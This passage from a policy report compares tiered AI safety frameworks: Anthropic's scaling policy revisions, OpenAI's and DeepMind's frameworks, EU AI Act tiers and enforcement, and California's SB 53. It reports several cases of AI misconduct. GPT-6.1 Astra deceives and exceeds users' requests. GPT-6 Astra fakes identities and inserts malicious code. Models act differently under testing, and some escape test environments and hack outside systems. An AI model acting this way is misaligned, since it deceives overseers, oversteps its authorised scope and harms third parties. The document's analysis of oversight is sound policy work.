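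A liquidity trigger would have gone off sooner if it had used SVB's internal tests, which the bank began failing eight months before the run. But SVB's managers responded to those failures partly by switching to less cautious assumptions, so a trigger based on the bank's own model would have been easy to escape. Regulators could instead have used the share of deposits above the insurance limit and the market value of the bank's securities, both of which SVB already reported. Neither measure seemed urgent when Congress chose the triggers in 1991, because most of the banks and thrifts failing then had made bad loans, and their insured depositors had stayed.

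## AI companies' own frameworks: safeguards tied to tested capabilities

AI companies write their own triggers for safeguards, unlike American banks, which follow capital triggers written by Congress. In a safety framework, a company states which dangerous abilities it will test its models for, which results count as a warning, and which safeguards must follow. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first such framework in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. Laws in California, New York and the EU now require leading developers to have a framework.

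### How an if-then commitment works

These frameworks consist of if-then commitments. If tests show that a model has a dangerous capability listed in the framework, the company must have specified safeguards in place before it releases the model or trains it further. For example, if a model could guide someone with a science degree through making a biological weapon, the company must first be able to block such requests and keep thieves from copying the model.

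People who disagree about how dangerous AI will become can still agree to require safeguards once a model reaches a tested capability threshold. A sceptic who expects no model to reach the threshold gives up little by agreeing, while someone who expects dangerous models gets safeguards in place before they cause harm.

A model's abilities can grow quickly between tests, though, so the warning has to come early enough. Anthropic's first policy added a margin for this. The company repeated its tests whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold. A model passed only if a model with six times its effective compute would still be below the threshold. Since the next test would come at four times, Anthropic should have had its warning before any model crossed the threshold.

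This worked only if Anthropic could predict a larger model's abilities from a smaller one's. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin, and that it could not confidently predict such a margin with its methods. It then removed the figure from the policy.

### Levels borrowed from biology laboratories

Anthropic called its tiers AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and modelled them loosely on the four biosafety levels that American health agencies set for laboratories. At biosafety level 1, students can handle harmless bacteria on an open bench. Level 2 covers microbes such as salmonella, and level 3 covers those that can cause serious disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. Scientists who study Ebola work at level 4, many of them in sealed suits with their own air supply.

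In Anthropic's 2023 policy, ASL-1 models posed no meaningful risk of catastrophe and ASL-2 models showed early signs of dangerous abilities. An ASL-3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, while biologists have detailed rules for all four biosafety levels.

AI safety levels differ from biosafety levels mainly in how the right level is chosen. Biologists can usually judge a microbe by its record, such as how it spreads, how many people it kills and whether a treatment exists. A new AI model has no record, so the company has to test for its abilities, and better prompts or new tools can add to them afterwards. Laboratories also contain microbes by keeping them away from the public, whereas AI companies earn money by giving the public access, so their safeguards have to stop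 a few dangerous users among millions of harmless ones.

Biologists also grade the microbe and the laboratory separately, because some experiments with the same microbe are riskier than others. Anthropic's first policy used one label for both the model and its safeguards. Since October 2024, "ASL" has referred only to a set of safeguards, and separate capability thresholds determine when the company must apply them.

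### From the pause commitment to level 3

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and release if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, point out that there was always an exception. At first it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy, from October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if any competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

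Anthropic first activated Level 3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company had not established that the model crossed the threshold for help with weapons, but it activated the safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models. The safeguards included classifiers, separate AI models that check users' requests and Claude's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic also tightened security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without restrictions.

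Anthropic (2026) says the cost of these safeguards is reasonable and that the policy led it to develop better classifiers. However, eight days before it activated level 3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a foreign state. The company explained that the weapons risk came from large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards, and that a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) was more likely than theft to make this possible.

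### What version 3.0 changed

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy. Version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause and separated the safeguards that Anthropic will adopt whatever its competitors do from those it recommends to the whole industry. Four smaller revisions followed by July, and on December 2 Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains four thresholds:

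| What AI systems can do | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends that every frontier developer show |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons of known kinds | Keep its level 3 protections or improve on them | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds | Apply level 3 protections to more uses, and advise governments on early detection | The same for well-funded teams, probably with security against theft by states |
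| Carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely, using wide access to sensitive systems | Report on the systems' abilities and tendencies and on its monitoring | The systems will not carry out such sabotage |
| Replace Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or help to double the pace of AI progress | Pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical development work, and publish an externally reviewed risk report | Neither outside users, nor insiders, nor the models themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe |

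The recommendations ask developers for a "strong argument" that risk is under control, whereas the older policy would have listed specific controls. Anthropic found such lists too rigid for future models, but it concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument.

Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model only if it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot yet show that it has contained the risk, or if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has not matched. It also publishes a roadmap of non-binding safety goals and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It can still pause voluntarily, and according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), it paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026.

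### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. But the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it expected, and its tests were not good enough to show whether a model had reached one. Uncertain results could justify precautions inside the company, but they were a weak argument for asking everyone else to take them. American politics had also shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic argues that a single company may be unable to implement some future safeguards, and cites a RAND study that found protecting model weights from the most capable states is "currently not possible".

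Its main reason was that if one developer paused and the others did not, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

In the cost test for a safeguard, this argument concerns the share of harm the safeguard would prevent. Suppose a pause costs $10 billion and the possible harm is $100 billion. If the pause would prevent half of that harm, it is worth its cost when the chance of the harm is above 1 in 5. If it would prevent only a tenth, because competitors will release equally capable models anyway, it breaks even only if the harm is certain. Classifiers that cost $50 million would be worth their cost when the chance is above 1 in 1,000 if they prevent half the harm, or above 1 in 200 if they prevent a tenth. Competition therefore weakens the case for a pause much more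 than the case for cheap safeguards, which fits what Anthropic dropped and what it kept.

The calculation assumes that competitors would ignore a pause. Williams and Freund think a pause could credibly signal danger and might prompt others to act, which would raise the share of harm the pause prevents. They think a risk report that called the danger unacceptable while defending the release would have much less effect.

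### Did the commitment give way when it began to bind?

Critics think Anthropic abandoned the commitment just as it was about to become burdensome, and the timing gives them some support. Under the old policy, a model crossed one threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The company then had to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one, for AI that doubles the pace of progress.

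Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed several complaints about Anthropic's conduct, including that it had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop. Dario Amodei replied that the company needed flexibility, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei also listed sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, such as strict biological safeguards and support for California's SB 53, and argued that its example influences other companies far more when its models are among the best.

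Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought a pause likely, and Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard. The old policy also gave the company a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could have meant a very costly pause. They would rather have an honest account of Anthropic's limits than a promise it would not keep. Still, they fault Anthropic for letting people believe the promise was binding, and they fear other companies will weaken their promises without being as transparent.

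Honesty is a good defence of the new policy, but making that defence means largely conceding the critics' point that a promise a company can rewrite is least reliable when the company has the most to lose by keeping it.

Even the remaining research threshold has proved hard to define. In Anthropic's example of a doubling, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in an ordinary year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. In July 2026, Anthropic specified that overall progress has to speed up. If progress would have fallen to half its usual rate without AI tools, and the tools only brought it back to normal, AI would have doubled the pace. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because it is looking for the start of runaway acceleration.

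### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, with two levels for each risk. OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a model at "High", meaning one that could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm. If a model reaches "Critical", meaning it could create new ways of causing such harm, OpenAI needs safeguards while it is still developing the model.

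The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "Critical Capability Levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and takes a more exploratory approach to models that might resist human control. When a model reaches one of these levels, the company must secure it suitably and document an argument that the risk is acceptable before releasing it. For advanced research abilities, this also applies to large-scale use inside the company.

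OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both made allowances for competition before Anthropic rewrote its policy. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but it must say so publicly. In February 2025, Google DeepMind described some of its safeguards as recommendations to the industry, because they would do little good if only one company adopted them. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy therefore brought the company closer to its main competitors.

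### Why a company may be unable to rule out danger

Capability tests are most useful while models clearly fail them. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its model could help someone make a biological weapon. It gives the model a quick test of biological knowledge that 99 percent of dangerous models and 90 percent of harmless ones would pass. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to about 2 percent. If it passes, the chance rises only to about 22 percent.

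Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low, but the results don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". A better test would measure whether a model's help makes people better at real laboratory work. Anthropic supported an extensive trial of this kind, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

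A low score can also mislead, because testers may not have brought out the model's full ability. In 2024, Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may notice tests more often, and be better at acting covertly, than the company believes.

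Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure the risk that people lose control of AI. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made a model safer or merely taught it to do well on those tests.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low" (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, ai.rud.is, 2026). It also revised its earlier assessment of known chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers. The gap suggests that, besides putting a model in the right tier, developers need to check that its safeguards are still working.

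METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the report's section on misalignment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did.

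An argument that relies on what models cannot do will stop being valid as the models improve, perhaps within a release or two. The review was also fairly limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote, although it did neither.

METR had deeper access when it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated R&D. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early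 warning threshold. Readers can check only part of the reasoning, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even for researchers who saw all of it.

Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) read METR's public findings as evidence that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material. Anthropic had activated part of its policy by November 19, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt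 säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one measuring whether it stayed within its authorised scope and the other whether it reported its own actions accurately (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

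These were alignment tests, which measure how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets formal levels only for dangerous capabilities, so a model could stay below every threshold and still be too deceptive to release.

Comparing a model with its predecessor has the same weakness as the 510(k) route for medical devices. It can show that a new model is worse, but not that the earlier one was safe. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) cites a report by the UK's AI Security Institute on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. In simulations, that model created fake identities to deceive developers and inserted malicious code into software projects, and it carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

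OpenAI lost a new product just before its annual developer conference because it acted on its doubts. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic, and Jackson saw signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems. The company limited the damage by keeping the same base model for future versions while it worked on the failings. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, so OpenAI went without an upgrade for only weeks. A company that had to stop until it could prove its models safe might wait much longer, since the tests may never give a clear answer.

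Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that the company was left to make it itself. Competitors that are behind, such as Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, have strong incentives to release a model despite similar results. Jackson therefore wants governments to assess new models and decide which are safe enough to release.

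## The EU AI Act: tiers by use and by training compute

OpenAI itself decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. This power comes from the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. The Act sorts AI systems into tiers by what people use them for, and separately sorts general-purpose models into tiers, mainly by training compute.

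### Four tiers of use

When the Commission proposed the law in 2021, its rules covered only how AI is used. This suits a technology that can recommend a film in one product and help decide who gets a loan in another. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from its research service, presents the tiers as a pyramid, with a few banned uses at the top and unregulated low-risk uses at the base.

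| Tier | Examples | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Scoring people on their social behaviour; apps that make fake nude images of real people | Nobody may sell or use them | February 2025; December 2026 for fake nudes |
| High-risk | Ranking job applicants, scoring borrowers; AI with a safety function in a medical device | Risk management, documentation, human oversight and others | December 2027 for listed uses; August 2028 for AI inside regulated products |
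| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with a machine or with artificial content | August 2026 |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters, video games | None specific to this tier | None |

A company that breaks one of the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for breaking the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3 percent.

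### How the Act treats software that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company sells software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. The software starts out as high-risk under the Act because employment is one of the eight sensitive areas listed in Annex III, and the entry for employment names software that filters applications or evaluates candidates. The Act doesn't ban this software, but it would ban a feature that judged candidates' emotions from video interviews.

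Article 6 exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. To qualify, the system has to perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or prepare material for a human assessment. A program that converts CVs into a single format would probably qualify, but the ranking software would not, because the exemption never covers profiling, the automated evaluation of personal traits such as someone's likely performance at work.

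The seller decides whether its system qualifies for the exemption. If it decides that the system does, it has to write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The Commission wanted to abolish this registration, but Parliament and the member states kept it in a simpler form, according to the law firm Cooley. Without the database, officials would have had trouble finding the systems that companies had placed in a lower tier.

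Because the ranking software is a high-risk system, its seller must look for risks throughout the product's life and reduce them, check the training data for errors and bias, and keep technical documentation. The seller must also design the software so that it records its own activity and a person can oversee and overrule it. After the sale, the seller must keep monitoring the software and report serious incidents.

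For most of the listed uses, including recruitment, the seller assesses its own compliance, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, which is also used on toys and household appliances. No outside body examines the software for these uses before it goes on sale. AI inside a medical device goes through the checks that already apply to the device. The high-risk tier is therefore closer to registering a chemical under REACH than to getting FDA approval for a heart valve.

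The employer must also follow the seller's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the software, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is being used. Rejected applicants can ask what part the software played in the decision. A public employer must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before it first uses the software. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is collecting comments on a template for this assessment until January 2027.

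National authorities check compliance once the software is on the market. They can demand documents, order a product off the market and reclassify a system whose seller wrongly claimed the exemption. If the seller also developed the general-purpose model inside the software, the Commission's AI Office usually supervises it instead. But many countries have been slow to set up their authorities. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their point of contact was, according to an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

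The tier depends on the purpose for which the seller offers the software, which causes problems when a product has no fixed purpose. A recruiter might paste 200 CVs into an ordinary chatbot and ask for a ranking, even though the developer never offered it as recruitment software. Under Article 25, an employer that uses a general system for a high-risk purpose can take on all the seller's duties. The employer could hardly fulfil them, because it knows almost nothing about how the developer trained the model.

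### Delay and relief in 2026

The duties for listed uses were due to begin on August 2, 2026. Six days earlier, a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect and postponed them by 16 months, to December 2, 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI inside regulated products by a year, to August 2, 2028.

The new law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), says that technical standards and national authorities were both late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Standards matter because regulators presume that a company following an official one complies with the matching part of the Act. According to the European Parliament, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

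Systems already on the market benefit even more. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a listed system sold before December 2, 2027, must comply only if its maker substantially modifies it after that date. Ranking software that went on sale in November 2027 could avoid the rules for years, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The United States gave a similar advantage to older chemicals and medical devices, and regulators took decades to catch up. Software changes more often than chemicals, so this exemption should expire sooner for most products. Still, it gives companies a reason to launch early and keep their updates small.

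The amendments also extend relief for small companies to firms with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. These firms can file simpler documentation, run simpler quality management systems and benefit from adjusted limits on fines. The European Union wanted to keep growing firms from suddenly facing the rules for large enterprises, but firms that outgrow the new limit will still face that sudden change. The limit also has little to do with risk, because a firm of 300 people can use AI to rank as many applicants as a firm of 3,000.

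Another change narrows the tier for AI inside products. An AI feature no longer counts as a safety component if it only assists users or improves performance or convenience, unless its failure would endanger people. The amendments are stricter in one area, where they ban apps that create fake nude images and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans apply from December 2, 2026, and also cover systems not built for the purpose if such images are a foreseeable result and the maker lacks adequate safeguards.

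Critics from both sides object to the amendments. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls them "more cosmetic than real", arguing that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time. More than a hundred civil society groups, by contrast, warned in a joint letter in November 2025 that the Commission's wider simplification plans would roll back digital rights.

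Some delay was reasonable, since companies could not use standards that did not exist. But the delay leaves job applicants without the Act's protections for another 16 months, and for longer where an employer uses older software. If the remaining standards are late again, the EU will have to decide in 2027 whether to delay the rules further.

### How the EU added tiers for models

When ChatGPT became popular after its release in late 2022, European lawmakers decided to regulate the underlying models as well as their uses, according to *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026). By autumn 2023, they were discussing basic duties for all such models and extra duties for "very capable" models and for general-purpose systems with many users.

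The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, supported setting tiers by model. Its *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023) counted more than 400 companies with generative AI products, about 14 with ordinary general-purpose models and about 10 with cutting-edge ones. Six companies had both ordinary and cutting-edge models. The Future Society wanted only the companies with cutting-edge models to face the full set of requirements. It proposed separating the two kinds of model by how general their abilities were, which it considered a good predictor of risk. Training compute could stand in for generality until someone found a good way to measure it. Developers know how much compute they use and can predict it, because it is one of their biggest costs.

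Google objected in an October 2023 paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, that a model's size or popularity does not predict its risk. More compute brings more ability only if the model's design, training method and data stay the same, and developers change these constantly. Small models can also learn from the answers of large ones. Two models trained with equal compute can differ greatly in safety if only one developer has tested its model carefully. Google also thought the number of users was a poor measure, since a model with a few users in critical jobs could do more damage than one that millions use for trivial tasks.

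Google preferred to regulate general-purpose AI only in high-risk uses. If there had to be a tier for models, Google wanted performance tests to define it, and compared these to car crash tests.

Google was right that compute doesn't reveal how dangerous a finished model is. The comparison with crash tests is less convincing, because carmakers test the safety of every new design, so no one has to choose which designs to test. Testing every AI model for help with biological weapons would burden hundreds of small developers for little benefit. Regulators can use a compute threshold to choose which models to test, even if it can't predict the results. Google also admitted that the tests for AI models were immature and wanted voluntary codes to define them. Three years later, the results can still be too ambiguous to place a model in a tier, as Anthropic found with its biology tests.

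In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for general-purpose models with codes of conduct. Negotiators reached a compromise in December that kept binding duties for all of these models. They dropped the separate tier for widely used systems and set the threshold for extra duties at 10^25 training operations.

### What happens at 10^25

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", its term for harm that could spread on a large scale. Developers can estimate the figure in advance, because training takes roughly six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Meta trained Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the total was

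6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25,

nearly four times the threshold.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it, so the Commission can hear of a model before its training ends. With the notification, the developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the upper tier.

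The Commission can also put a model in the upper tier even if it is below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It considers criteria such as the model's test results, its number of users and its access to tools. After six months, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

If a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, the developer therefore bears the burden of proving that it is not dangerous, much as companies must make the case for a chemical under REACH authorisation. For models below that threshold, the Commission has to find the danger, as EPA had to with asbestos. A small but dangerous model could escape the upper tier unless officials or the scientific panel notice it.

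Developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some exceptions for open-source models. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce any large-scale risks they find. They must report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and tampering.

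### How many models are above the threshold

Epoch AI counted 33 models above the threshold up to around mid-2025, and 22 more that might be above it. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens more would probably cross it within months. The number today is therefore almost certainly well above 33.

The models on the list differ widely in training compute. Epoch AI puts Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, at 1.1 × 10^25 floating-point operations, but this is a rough estimate and the true figure could easily be below the EU's threshold of 10^25. It puts xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26, about 42 times as much, yet both would be in the same tier. If the EU adopted the American threshold of 10^26, only 2 of the 25 models for which Epoch gives a figure would exceed it.

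The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and the Act requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with the technology. France and Germany have pressed for a higher threshold to help their own companies, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also support a revision (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April the Commission still hadn't committed to changing the threshold, and the amendments that took effect in July did not change it.

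Raising the threshold would free the AI Office from supervising many ordinary models. But as training methods improve, developers can get dangerous abilities from less compute, so a higher threshold would make the Commission rely more on designating models individually. The February note put off work on the criteria for systemic risk. If the Commission raises the threshold before it has better criteria, more of the dangerous models could end up in the lower tier.

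### The Code of Practice

The Act describes the duties for models with systemic risk in only a few lines. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts, including Bengio, drafted the code, and the Commission endorsed it in 2025.

Under the Code, a developer has to write a safety framework much like Anthropic's or OpenAI's, with its own risk tiers defined by what a model can do. Before releasing a model, it must send the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards. It must also report within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and within 15 days if a model seriously damages someone's health or property. So in practice, compute determines which developers must have a framework, and the framework then matches safeguards to each model's abilities.

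Signing is voluntary. Bertuzzi reports that most leading Western developers have signed, but Meta has not. A developer that hasn't signed has the same legal duties but must show in another way that it meets them. Signing does not prove compliance. The European Parliament points out that only an official standard creates a legal presumption of compliance, and by October 2026 the Commission had not asked for one for general-purpose models.

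Like voluntary frameworks, the Code leaves much of the judgement to developers. But a company that ignored its own framework could now face a fine for failing to manage systemic risk, whereas Anthropic was free to drop its promise to pause.

### What the AI Office has enforced

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now request information, test models, demand safeguards and have a model withdrawn. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues, and to use its formal powers if these fail, as the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* explains.

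The new powers faced a test almost at once. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to 高, Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators in Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. Anthropic admitted that one of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. By July 31, the Commission was in talks with both companies (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

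The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The Commission did not name the recipients, but said it had left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them.

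In September, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to "get their house in order" and reminded them that the Commission could recall models (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The only enforcement steps reported so far are requests for information.

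The Act may not apply to these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to address risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. If the Article 2 exclusion applies to these models, officials could learn during training that a developer is building a very powerful model, yet have little power over that model if it caused harm before release.

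The Commission also has few people for the work. Its unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The FAA office that oversaw Boeing's certification work had 45 and still knew too little about MCAS. The Commission plans to rely partly on outside scientists and specialist safety firms. Uuk summarises an open letter in which several non-profits and researchers warn that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers say about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results.

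With so few staff, the AI Office has to choose which risks to pursue. Bertuzzi quotes Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who fears that the recent incidents will draw all the office's attention to cyberattacks and loss of control, and away from discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights. Strict enforcement could also provoke the Trump administration, which has attacked earlier EU action against American technology companies.

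## United States laws and bills: tiers by training compute and company size

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act, so the first American rules for frontier models came from the states. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, uses training compute to decide which developers to cover, as the EU does, and then sorts those developers by revenue.

### California's two tiers

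SB 53 covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's provisions apply only to large developers, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025).

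Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on it. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The law bars retaliation against employees who warn of catastrophic dangers.

A large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk in its model reports, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological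 or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow its own framework. But the law sets no standard for how strict a framework must be, and a company can change its commitments if it publishes the change and its reasons. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the state attorney general, Rob Bonta, is monitoring compliance with SB 53. Bonta has also sued OpenAI, alleging that it failed to secure and monitor the models that hacked Hugging Face.

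New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and it creates an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator. Illinois has a third law, SB 315, which the sponsors of the main federal bill describe as closely related to the other two.

### The three tiers of the FRONTIER Act

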